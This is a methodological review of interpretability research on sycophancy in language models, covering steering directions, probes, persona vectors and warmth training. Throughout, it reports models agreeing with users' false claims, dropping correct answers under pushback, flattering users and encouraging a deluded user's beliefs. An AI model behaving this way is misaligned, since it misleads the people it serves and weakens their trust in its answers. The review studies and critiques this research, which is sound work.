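If each cell has the same number of replies, half of the agreeing replies and half of the disagreeing replies are correct. The omitted-trait term is then zero, so subtracting the average disagreeing reply from the average agreeing one gives a direction for agreement alone.

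Sycophantic agreement is one cell of this grid rather than one of its factors, so a researcher looking for its direction has to choose what to compare it with, and the result depends on that choice. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a different comparison from Buchan and reached a different conclusion about whether steering can reduce sycophantic agreement without harming genuine agreement.

### A grid of agreement, correctness and praise

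Vennemeyer and colleagues filled the grid from nine datasets. One contains 8,000 arithmetic problems, and the other eight each have about 4,000 items on simple facts, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They also varied praise independently by adding phrases such as "That was such an insightful question" to the replies. Some replies instead contained phrases like "You are not exceptional", which resemble praise but don't flatter, so that the direction for praise would not merely reflect certain words. The user was a mathematics professor, so that being called brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would be excessive even when the answer was right.

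The neutral question tested whether the model knew the right answer. To pass, the model had to assign that answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the most likely alternative and give it in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies.

For each trait, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from activations at the end of the reply, comparing examples of the trait with all other examples. To compare traits across subjects, they then took the main component shared by the directions from the nine datasets.

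In layers 2 to 10 of Alibaba's 48-layer Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. These layers represent agreement but hardly distinguish the two kinds. The directions began to diverge around layer 10, and their cosine similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. They partly realigned from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosine similarities below 0.2 at every layer.

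Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier based on the directions labelled 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine but only 24 as disagreements. In the late layers, it labelled 749 as genuine.

### Steering from a floor and a ceiling

Two directions can differ without the model using them separately, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered three models. They added the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise, and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points. The side effect is the larger of the changes in the two other traits. A layer counts as selective if the target trait changed by at least three points and by at least three times the side effect.

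| Model | Target trait | Change in target | Side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
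| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

The rows on agreement are weaker evidence than they look because the rates started near their limits. Before steering, the model accepted nearly every true claim and rejected nearly every false one. Half the claims were true, so genuine agreement started near its maximum of 50% of all answers, and sycophantic agreement started near 0%.

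Both interventions would look selective even if the model had only one agreement direction, with no information about correctness. Adding that direction would make the model accept more false claims, but genuine agreement could not rise any further. Subtracting it would make the model reject more true claims, but sycophantic agreement could not fall any further. The setup could have revealed an opposite side effect, such as genuine agreement falling when sycophantic agreement rose, and the small numbers in the table are evidence against that.

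The praise rows don't show whether steering made the model's ordinary answers more flattering, because the researchers measured praise by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and using a classifier to judge the adjective.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also deleted the part of the activation that lay along the directions found for one trait across all nine datasets. In the later layers, that trait became undetectable and the other two remained detectable. In the early layers, deleting genuine agreement also made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, as one would expect if the two share a general agreement signal there. Steering one trait remained selective even after they deleted the directions for the other two.

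This check confirms the geometry but adds little to it, because deleting one of two nearly perpendicular directions leaves most of the other in place, so detection of the other trait should survive. The steering part of the check started from the same floor and ceiling as before.

### Weaker effects on harder questions

The SycophancyEval benchmark provides a better test of selectivity because the rates of agreement with false and true claims both had room to change. Vennemeyer and colleagues used 2,451 of its prompts, in which users suggest answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what lies underneath Denver airport. They did not filter the prompts by what the model knew. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with a false claim and 6.2% agreed with a true one.

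Subtracting the direction for sycophantic agreement reduced sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Adding it raised sycophantic agreement by 2.9 points and genuine agreement by 0.1. Adding the direction for genuine agreement raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. A single agreement direction should have moved both rates each time, so these results are stronger evidence against one than the larger effects on simple questions.

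These effects are small, however, given that the researchers steered eight times as strongly as before. The paper reports selectivities of 4.5 and 2.9, but these are just the changes in the target trait, because the formula counts any side effect below one point as one point. They also don't account for the different baselines. The 4.5-point fall removed about 9% of the sycophantic agreement, while the 2.9-point rise increased genuine agreement by almost half.

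In SYCON-Bench, a user presses a false assumption over several turns, without the fixed templates of the main experiment. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed new directions from labelled replies in this benchmark. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model stop challenging the user 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. The number of times the model changed its position differed much less, rising by 0.14 with the sycophantic direction and 0.10 with the genuine one. Because the user's assumptions are false, the benchmark also cannot show whether steering against sycophancy would stop the model from accepting true ones.

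### Asking about both sides of a topic

Buchan used **dual-stance evaluation**, in which a user says in one conversation that cats are better pets than dogs, and in another that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees with both is following the user's stated opinion. The method doesn't need a correct answer, so it can cover matters of taste as well as facts.

Asking a model about the opposite claim as well can help distinguish sycophancy from a stable preference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so it had a fairly stable preference. The first result alone could have been mistaken for sycophancy. On seven of 25 topics, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Six of these were matters of taste, and the seventh was whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs.

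Steering towards disagreement reduced agreement by 89% on these seven topics, but by only 14% on established facts with a similar baseline. That baseline, 96%, matches the average for only five of the six facts. Before steering, the model accepted the other fact, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, only 55% of the time. Buchan reports a 20% reduction across all six facts.

The steering was therefore not specific to sycophancy, but its effect was far from uniform. The lower of a topic's two agreement rates predicted how much steering would reduce agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on twelve new ones. In a smaller check, a random direction produced a difference of 7 percentage points between sycophantic and factual items, compared with 75 for the real direction.

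Models with similar baselines may still differ in confidence. A model that gives YES a probability of 95% and one that gives it 99.99% will both agree in nearly all of 20 sampled replies, but steering that changes the first model's answer may not change the second's. Buchan acknowledges that agreeing with both sides may indicate shallow agreement rather than sycophancy. Comparing the probabilities of YES and NO before and after steering would help to separate shallow agreement from sycophancy.

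Buchan also tested whether the activations distinguish the two kinds of agreement. The ten directions along which activations varied most before sycophantic agreement overlapped little with the ten for factual agreement. Their similarity was 0.15, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.32 when the same activations were split at random into two groups. But the steering direction lay about equally within both sets, with 31% of its squared length in one and 33% in the other. According to Buchan, the distinction could be read from the activations, but steering along this direction could not change one kind of agreement without changing the other.

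This comparison doesn't control for topic. The sycophantic statements were mostly about pets, drinks or seasons, and the factual ones were mostly about vaccines or the moon landing. The real split separates these topics while a random split mixes them, so the low similarity may reflect topic as well as the kind of agreement. Comparing one half of the sycophantic topics with the other half would show how much difference topic makes on its own.

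The sycophancy also depended on the prompt, which told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. Without steering, agreement on a subset of the sycophantic topics was 93% with this prompt and 5% with a neutral one. However, steering did more damage to true statements under the neutral prompt. At half the previous strength, the same direction reduced agreement with three established facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop to 97% under the friendly prompt. These percentages come from about 30 replies each, so a single fact could account for most of the drop under the neutral prompt. Still, an audit that used only the friendly prompt would have missed that drop.

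### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The main reason is what each study subtracted. Suppose that agreeing with the user adds a direction *g* to the activation, that giving a correct answer adds a direction *t*, and that the two effects simply add. Relative to incorrect disagreement, the averages of the four cells are then

- *g* for sycophantic agreement,
- *g* + *t* for genuine agreement,
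- *t* for correct disagreement,
- 0 for incorrect disagreement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared one cell with the other three combined. If the cells are equal in size, the direction for sycophantic agreement is *g* − (*g* + 2*t*)/3, which points along *g* − *t*. The same calculation for genuine agreement gives a direction along *g* + *t*. In a balanced grid, subtracting disagreement from agreement gives *g* alone. Buchan subtracted in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign.

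These directions should have different effects even in the same model. Subtracting *g* − *t* pushes the model towards disagreeing and towards answering correctly. Both pushes favour the correct answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement may survive. Subtracting *g* alone pushes the model towards disagreeing whether or not the user is right, so it reduces both sycophantic and genuine agreement. Each study's main result is what we would expect from the comparison it used.

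Buchan's items did not form a balanced grid, which probably made the side effect worse. On established facts, the model almost always agreed with the true version and disagreed with the false one. Agreement was therefore correlated with the truth of the user's statement, so the direction towards disagreement may also have represented "this statement is false". Adding such a direction when the model is asked whether the Earth is round would make it more likely to answer no.

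The two studies also read activations at different positions. Vennemeyer and colleagues read them at the end of a completed reply, after the model had processed a correct or incorrect answer. Buchan read them just before the reply began, when the model had processed the user's statement but had not yet written an answer.

Layer depth is a weaker explanation. Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, and in the other study the early layers contained little more than a general agreement signal. But Buchan found the same lack of specificity at layer 16, and steering at layer 24 had almost no effect.

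The two studies also used "sycophantic agreement" for different behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues meant repeating a claim that the model knows to be false. Buchan's model rarely did this, accepting false versions of the established facts less than 6% of the time. The 89% reduction mostly concerns questions without a right answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that directions for sycophancy about facts and about opinions need not be similar, since their cosine was 0.84 in a Gemma model but −0.11 in a Llama model.

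The choice of model probably matters less here, because Vennemeyer and colleagues found their pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that Buchan studied. Buchan also tried Mistral-7B, but steering reduced its sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of specificity. A direct comparison would require computing both kinds of direction from the same balanced items, at the same layer and token, and steering from baselines that leave room for both increases and decreases.

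### Whether the direction encodes truth

Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ by definition in whether the answer is true. A direction that separates them could therefore be a **truth direction**, which separates true from false statements whether or not a user has expressed a view.

The two-direction calculation shows how far this explanation can go. If *g* and *t* are perpendicular, the cosine between the two agreement directions is

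(|*g*|² − |*t*|²) / (|*g*|² + |*t*|²).

Here |*g*| and |*t*| are the lengths of the shifts due to agreement and correctness. The cosine is 0.99 if the correctness shift is 7% as long as the agreement shift, and 0.07 if it is 93% as long. A model could therefore produce the pattern found in Qwen3-30B by representing agreement in its early layers and correctness in slightly later ones, without any representation specific to sycophancy. Deleting *g* + *t* would then leave *g* − *t* detectable in the later layers but not in the early ones, as Vennemeyer and colleagues also found.

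There is particular reason to suspect that truth influences the results of this experiment. Eight of the nine datasets are adapted from ones that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used to study how models represent true and false statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues also followed Marks and Tegmark in reading activations at the end of a statement. A reply such as "I think 18 − 12 = 5" ends in the kind of falsehood that is easy to detect with these datasets.

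The four cells cannot reveal a component that belongs only to sycophancy, because agreement and correctness together determine a third variable, whether the user's claim is true. In the example at the start, if the model agreed and was wrong, the user was wrong too. Any set of four averages can be written exactly as a baseline plus one shift for agreement, one for a correct answer and one for a true claim, with nothing left over to indicate an additional component.

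A fifth kind of reply would break this tie. Suppose the user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 4. The model disagrees, its answer is wrong, and the user's claim is false as well. The grid puts this reply in the same cell as a wrong answer to a user who is right, but separating the two allows a test. If the three effects simply add, then

genuine agreement = sycophantic agreement + correct disagreement + incorrect disagreement with a true claim − 2 × incorrect disagreement with a false claim,

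where each term is an average activation. A clear departure from this equation would show that the model represents some combination of the variables as more than the sum of its parts.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared prompts where a user proposes a wrong answer to a trivia question with prompts where the user proposes the right one. The activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model replied, so the "sycophancy direction" reflects whether the user's claim is false, regardless of whether the model goes on to agree. In six models, the cosine between this direction and an ordinary truth direction was between 0.44 and 0.73. With shuffled labels, the cosine rarely exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.30 to 0.50 depending on the model, so the overlap is clear in some models and slight in others.

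The overlap disappeared when the statements had no truth value. A direction for agreeing or disagreeing with contested claims, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza, had a cosine with the truth direction of less than 0.14 in absolute value. This is what one would expect if the earlier overlap came from whether the statements were true.

Pandey interprets the overlap as a sign that models detect the user's error and agree anyway. As evidence, Pandey reports that switching off a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, increased sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) respond in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that heads found by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions probably reflect truthfulness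 rather than the user's opinion. The two readings are compatible, since heads that detect falsehood could normally reduce agreement, but in that case the heads are not the source of the sycophancy.

Other experiments suggest that truth only partly explains sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that abandoned a correct answer when the user expressed doubt. Steering along a truth direction made Gemma-3-4B's answers more accurate before and after the challenge, but it hardly changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Steering against a sycophancy direction reduced that rate from 40.7% to 34.4%. The truth and sycophancy directions in individual heads had an average cosine of −0.22.

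Pandey attributes the low overlap to prompt format, because the truth direction came from single questions and the sycophancy direction came from conversations that included a challenge. This may well explain the low cosine similarity, but it explains the steering results less well, since steering with the truth direction did improve the answers that followed the challenge.

Probes give similarly mixed results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to recognise five types of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and facts within fiction. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one type usually worked on the others. But the probes did little better than chance on replies in which the model had abandoned its own answer for the user's. They should have worked if the model represented these replies simply as false statements. A single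 probe trained on all the data did work, so ordinary and sycophantic falsehoods also share a direction.

Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes is an unreliable guide to whether they detect the same thing. It accounted for 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, while a version that gives more weight to the dimensions along which activations vary accounted for 98%. The cosine of 0.07 in Qwen3-30B may therefore overstate or understate how separate the two kinds of agreement are.

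A more direct approach is to change the answer without involving an opinion. Chen and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on its own. In one version, the user named a wrong option, say B, and the model switched to B. In a control version, the user gave no opinion, but the researchers swapped the letters so that B labelled the right answer, and the model correctly answered B. Because the model answered B in both versions, the letter itself cannot explain any difference between them.

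The researchers then replaced activations in each version, layer by layer, with those from the original question. This began to restore the original answer at layer 17 in the control version and around layer 12 in the version with an opinion, so information about the opinion had reached the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieved its answer.

A small set of early heads carried this information. Probes on their output could identify the wrong answer the user had named, but could at best weakly identify the correct one. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophantic agreement and left accuracy nearly unchanged on questions where the user gave no opinion. This is better evidence than the grid provides for a component that represents the user's opinion rather than the truth. But the users in these tests always named a wrong option, so the tests don't show what would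 happen if the user were right about something the model did not know, when deferring would improve the answer.

### How well genuine agreement represents helpfulness

Genuine agreement covers one part of helpfulness, confirming what the user has got right. When the user is wrong, correct disagreement is the most helpful cell in the grid. Neither cell measures whether a reply is clear, complete or suited to the user's goal. An intervention could preserve every genuine agreement in these tests and still make a model's replies curt, evasive or short on explanation.

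*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that politeness, empathy and building rapport are often desirable, but can also reinforce what a user says without checking it. The same sympathetic sentence may be appropriate in one conversation and sycophantic in another, so counting agreeing or friendly replies is not enough to identify sycophancy.

No published study appears to compare a helpfulness direction with a sycophancy direction. The nearest is *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), which compared a sycophancy direction with directions for the six personality traits of the HEXACO model, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. In preliminary results from small Llama and Qwen models, sycophancy aligned most strongly with extraversion. These results are cosine similarities and were not tested by steering. The texts for sycophancy and extraversion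 may also share a lively style, which would be another omitted trait.

A factorial design could fill the gap. For feedback on a weak essay, one factor could be whether the reply overpraises the essay, and the other whether it identifies the main flaw and explains how to fix it. All four combinations are possible, since a reply can call an essay brilliant and still say exactly which paragraph needs rewriting. Raters' general impressions would be a poor measure of helpfulness because people tend to like praise. Improvement in the writer's next draft would be a better measure.

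## Whether sycophancy is one trait, and what it varies with

An experiment that crosses sycophancy with helpfulness treats sycophancy as a single factor, but it may be several. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers have measured it as agreement with false claims, endorsement of users' conduct, support for their political views, and failure to question how users frame a situation. If a model produces these behaviours by different means, a direction computed from a mixture of them may fit none of them well, and its overlap with helpfulness will depend on the mixture.

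Cognitive scientists face a similar problem when they ask whether two abilities depend on one process or two. A brain injury might leave a patient able to recognise objects but not faces. This could happen even with a single recognition process if faces are harder to recognise, because mild damage would affect them first. A second patient who recognises faces but not objects rules out this explanation, because faces can't be both harder and easier than objects. Such a pair of cases is called a **double dissociation**.

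In a language model, the equivalent is one intervention that changes trait A but not B, and another that changes B but not A. One of these alone is not enough. Steering might change only A because B is already at its floor or ceiling, as happened with genuine agreement in the experiments on simple facts.

### Sycophancy about facts and about opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn applied this idea in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They generated two sets of 3,000 short conversations. In the factual set, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user objects with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." In the opinion set, the user states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees from a neutral position, and the user objects in the same way. The model being tested then writes the next reply, which counts as sycophantic if it accepts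 the false claim or adopts the opinion.

For each type, the researchers trained a probe and computed a steering direction, then tested each on both types. For the probe scores below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The steering figures are the largest changes in the rate of sycophancy, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophancy tested | Probe trained on same type | Probe trained on other type | Steering with same type | Steering with other type |
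|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 | 64 |
| | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 | 11 |
| | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, either direction could nearly replace the other, and their cosine similarity was 0.84. In Llama, the probes transferred poorly, steering with the other type's direction had much less effect, and the cosine similarity was −0.11. The two labels therefore seem to correspond to nearly the same direction in Gemma but to two different directions in Llama, so a developer can't assume that a division found in one model will hold in another.

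Even the Llama result falls short of a double dissociation. The opinion direction was fairly selective, moving opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11. But the factual direction moved opinion sycophancy by 19 points, almost as much as the 22 points it moved factual sycophancy, even though the two directions hardly overlap.

Separating the two types did help with steering. With one direction computed from both types of conversation, Baez and colleagues could lower factual sycophancy in Llama to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% without spoiling too many replies. With two directions at separately chosen strengths, they could lower them to 9% and 7%. Some of this gain may come from trying many combinations of two strengths, which gives more chances of finding a good setting. Each figure is also the lowest rate found for that type alone, and one setting may not achieve both.

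Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, phrasing and length, but caution that sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies may still differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy. Their own check suggests that this is a serious concern. A classifier given only the words of Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on factual and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, barely below the probes' scores. The activations came from the end of the reply, after the model had written something like "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" If Gemma apologises in similar words about facts and opinions while Llama's wording varies more, directions for apologetic wording alone could produce the pattern in the table. In Llama, the word-based classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, which leaves more room for the probes to be detecting something beyond wording.

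Another check shows that even perfect separability can be weak evidence that two behaviours are distinct. In both models, a probe could distinguish factual from opinion sycophancy almost without error. But it could also distinguish the two types of conversation when the model had stood firm, because conversations about facts differ from conversations about opinions.

### Modes and degrees

Sycophancy can also be divided by apparent motive. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed three modes of agreement that resemble warmth, approval-seeking and fear of conflict in people, without claiming that models have these motives. They told Gemma-2-9B to play a character of each kind, or a neutral one, in 948 situations involving social pressure. From layer 14 onwards, probes identified the character perfectly. A judge model that read only the replies identified it 57.8%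 of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Jain and colleagues concluded that the modes are distinct inside the model even though they produce similar replies.

That comparison favours the probes. The prompt described the character, and the probes used activations from the end of the prompt, so they only had to detect which description the model had been given. A text classifier applied to the prompts would presumably also score 100%.

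To deal with this problem, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios without any character description, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. New probes still distinguished the three modes 96.7% of the time at layer 18. But the warmth scenarios all involved a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the approval scenarios all offered a social reward, and the conflict scenarios all involved someone hostile. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected these situations rather than the modes. A stricter test applied the probes trained on the character prompts to the new scenarios. After a correction for the overall shift that any character description causes, those probes classified 81.7% of the scenarios correctly at layer 22, where chance was 33%. So the two sets of prompts have something in common, though it could be as general as emotional tone.

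The three modes' average shifts from the neutral character also pointed in similar directions, with pairwise cosines between 0.63 and 0.87. Jain and colleagues attribute this overlap to a shared sycophancy direction, but subtracting the same baseline from all three creates some overlap by itself. If the four average activations were all equally far from one another, the cosines would be exactly 0.5, so 0.5 is a better point of comparison than zero.

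Interventions did little to separate the modes. Removing a mode's main directions had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output, after correcting for the effect of random directions. Jain and colleagues did not test whether steering can turn one mode into another, so they have not shown a double dissociation. The replies differed clearly only in flattery, which scored 0.82 out of 1 for the approval-seeking character and 0.52 for the conflict-avoiding one.

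Flattery also dominates an experiment that varied the amount of sycophancy. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite neutral replies three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so, which gave seven levels including the original. Using a 65,536-feature sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, they kept the features whose average activation never fell from one level to the next as replies moved away from neutral in either direction. They reasoned that a feature that tracks the degree of a behaviour is less likely to be an incidental correlate.

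The filter cannot exclude a correlate that rises along with the behaviour, and several did. A judge model rated the replies from 0 to 4 on seven attributes. One step above neutral, overt flattery rose from 1.2 to 4.0 and positive sentiment from 2.0 to nearly 4.0. Conformity with the user's beliefs barely moved, from 1.6 to 1.7, and fell to about 1.0 at the next level. The combined activation of the selected features followed the same pattern:

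| Attribute of the reply | Correlation with the selected features |
|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.75 |
| Over-eagerness | 0.71 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.69 |
| Politeness | 0.33 |
| Submissive language | 0.26 |
| Failure to correct false assumptions | 0.03 |
| Conformity with the user's beliefs | 0.03 |

Bohacek and colleagues count all seven attributes as aspects of sycophancy and conclude that their features track it. It seems safer to conclude only that they found features for effusive praise, one of which activated on a reply that began "Dearest Supreme Being". This narrower reading fits the earlier finding that praise and agreement have separate directions. The labels are also correlated. Flattery, eagerness and positive sentiment rose together, so we cannot tell from the data which of the three a given feature represents.

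The features have some causal influence. The test scored replies on how much they validated the user, avoided directness and accepted the user's framing. Setting the features to zero lowered the score to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for steering with a persona vector. Instructing the model not to be sycophantic also gave 0.33. The test used only 50 scenarios and did not measure whether the replies remained helpful.

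### Giving way under pushback

Even a behaviour as narrow as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects may not be one trait. Aamir and Bin Adil found that how often a model does this depends on the kind of objection, and that the effect differs between models. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer 49.7% of the time when the user asked whether it was sure, and 37.7% of the time when the user said the answer was upsetting. Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite pattern, switching 37.8% and 52.4% of the time.

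If sycophancy were a single tendency, stronger in some models than in others, the model that gave way more often to one objection should also have given way more often to the other. The reversal is a behavioural counterpart of a double dissociation, with two models in place of two patients. But part of the reversal comes from how Aamir and Bin Adil counted. Llama dropped its answer without choosing another 24 times out of 164 when asked whether it was sure, and 12 times after the emotional appeal. If these cases also count as giving way, the difference between the two objections in Llama shrinks from 15 points to 7.

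Grading by word-matching can miss this behaviour. If the correct answer is Mars and the reply says "not Mars, it's Venus", a program that searches for "Mars" marks the reply as correct. Compared with a judge model that looked for the final answer, word-matching underestimated the share of replies in which the model gave in, by 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama. Such labels put some of these replies in the same group as those in which the model didn't give in, so a direction computed to separate the two groups would be based on mixed data.

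Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction for predicting when the two models they studied would give in, although both often did. Baez and colleagues' probes scored above 0.9 on similar behaviour. A likely reason for the difference is that Baez and colleagues read the activations after the reply, when its wording reveals the outcome, while Aamir and Bin Adil read them before the reply and had to predict it. Aamir and Bin Adil's models were also much smaller.

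They propose that researchers repeat their checks (testing on left-out questions, shuffling the labels, looking for a direction known to exist and setting a passing score in advance) before claiming that a direction can be used for steering. They also compared replies in which the model gave way with replies in which it held firm on the same question, so that a difference in topic could not be mistaken for a difference in sycophancy. Attention heads are still a plausible place to look, since Genadi and colleagues reduced the same behaviour by steering them.

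### Traits that move together in training

Persona vectors make it possible to track several traits at once. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated procedure that takes a written definition of a trait, generates prompts that encourage or discourage it, and computes a difference-in-means direction from the responses. The paper mainly studied sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts) and "evil". A model trained on mathematics problems with mistaken answers came to show all three.

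This side effect of training does not show that the three directions overlap. The mistaken answers might have strengthened one component that all three traits share, or shifted three separate components. A method Anthropic calls preventative steering could help distinguish these explanations. It adds an unwanted persona vector to the activations during training, so that training changes the model less in that direction. If adding only the sycophancy vector also prevented the rise in hallucination, a shared component would be the more likely explanation. Preventative steering limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on a test of general knowledge, whereas steering against them after training made the models less capable.

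The sycophancy vector also responds to more than sycophancy. In a large collection of real conversations, some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated it. The model may represent complying with these requests as a kind of sycophancy, or the vector may contain an omitted trait such as affection.

How researchers elicit a trait affects the vector they get. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for sycophancy, evil, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. Different ways of eliciting the same trait all gave vectors that worked for steering, but each brought out different facets of the trait. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vectors, but could still steer the finished model towards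 the same traits.

A low cosine similarity between two directions is therefore weak evidence that they control different behaviours. Aamir and Bin Adil cite a similar result by Kelkar and colleagues, who steered models with persona vectors for doubt and scrutiny. These vectors reduced sycophancy 68–98% as much as a dedicated sycophancy direction did, even though they were largely independent of that direction geometrically.

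The comparison with personality traits is only geometric. Besides the overlap with extraversion, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* reports a notable correlation between sycophancy and honesty-humility, and little or none with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. The standard description of low scorers on honesty-humility includes flattering others to get what they want, so this trait is related to sycophancy by definition.

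### Training models to be warm

Users have trouble separating warmth from sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures how sycophantic a response seems when there is no correct answer to compare it with. One of its three facets, excitement, correlates with favourable impressions of the AI, while another, obsequiousness, does not. The paper also reports a link between sycophancy and empathy, and warns that the qualities that make an AI feel understanding may also make it sycophantic. These correlations between users' labels do not show whether making a model warmer would make it more sycophantic.

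Ibrahim and colleagues tested this directly by training models to be warmer. As a side effect, errors rose by 11 points when a user stated a false belief. Only part of that rise is sycophancy, because errors also rose by about 7 points when the user stated no belief and there was nothing to agree with. The difference of about 4 points is a better estimate of how much the training increased sycophancy. No user in these tests stated a correct belief, so the results do not show whether the warm models agree more with everyone or only with users who are wrong.

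The size of the effect depended on what else the user said. When users mentioned feeling sad, the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. When they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap shrank to 5.2. The training probably did not cause the extra errors by damaging the models generally, since the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from an 8.6-point fall in knowledge for the smallest model. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

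Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversations, and the people who rate responses may reward warmth over correctness. In either case, correlated traits in the training data would have caused a side effect in the trained model.

A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *emergent sycophancy*, tested which part of warmth matters. It trained separate models on responses with a warm tone, a cold tone, added emoji, or an opening compliment, then tested them in simulated conversations with an increasingly deluded user. The warm model encouraged the delusions more than a control model did, and the cold model encouraged them less. The compliment model seemed to encourage them slightly more than the control, and the emoji model showed no clear difference. The test used only nine conversation scripts, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

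The author also had trouble reproducing the original test. A user's wrong suggestion improved the model's answer on about as many questions as it worsened it. The author used different code and data and says this may be the cause, but the result is a reason for caution about the 4-point estimate.

Telling an untrained model to add compliments had a stronger effect than training a model on them. The training data left the rest of each response unchanged, whereas a model following the instruction writes the rest of its reply after the compliment. This supports one of the author's two explanations, that a friendly opening influences the text that follows it. The other is that training brings out a broadly sycophantic persona. Deleting the compliment before the trained model continues its reply would help decide between them, because the effect should persist if it comes from a persona and disappear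 if it comes from the opening words.

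## Removing the part that two directions share

Training a model to be warm also made it more sycophantic, and steering towards one of these traits could similarly affect the other. When two directions overlap, one remedy is to subtract from the first the part that lies along the second, then steer with what remains. This operation, called **projection**, always gives a direction perpendicular to the second, but it doesn't guarantee that the new direction controls only one trait.

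### Projection and the order of removal

Let *p* be a direction for positive emotion and *c* a direction for compliance, both of length one, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. For example, *p* could be (1, 0) and *c* could be (0.6, 0.8). The component of *c* along *p* is 0.6·*p*, or (0.6, 0), and subtracting it from *c* leaves (0, 0.8). This remainder has 64% of the squared length of *c*, and the part shared with *p* has the other 36%.

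Here *p* stayed whole, so the shared part counts as positive emotion. A researcher could equally keep *c* whole and project it out of *p*, and the shared part would then count as compliance. Suppose training shifts a model's activations by *p* + *c*. Positive emotion accounts for 80% of the shift's squared length if *p* stays whole and 20% if *c* does, with compliance making up the rest. Averaging the shares from both orders, as the Shapley value does, gives each trait half, but the same method attributes 18% of a shift along *c* alone to positive emotion.

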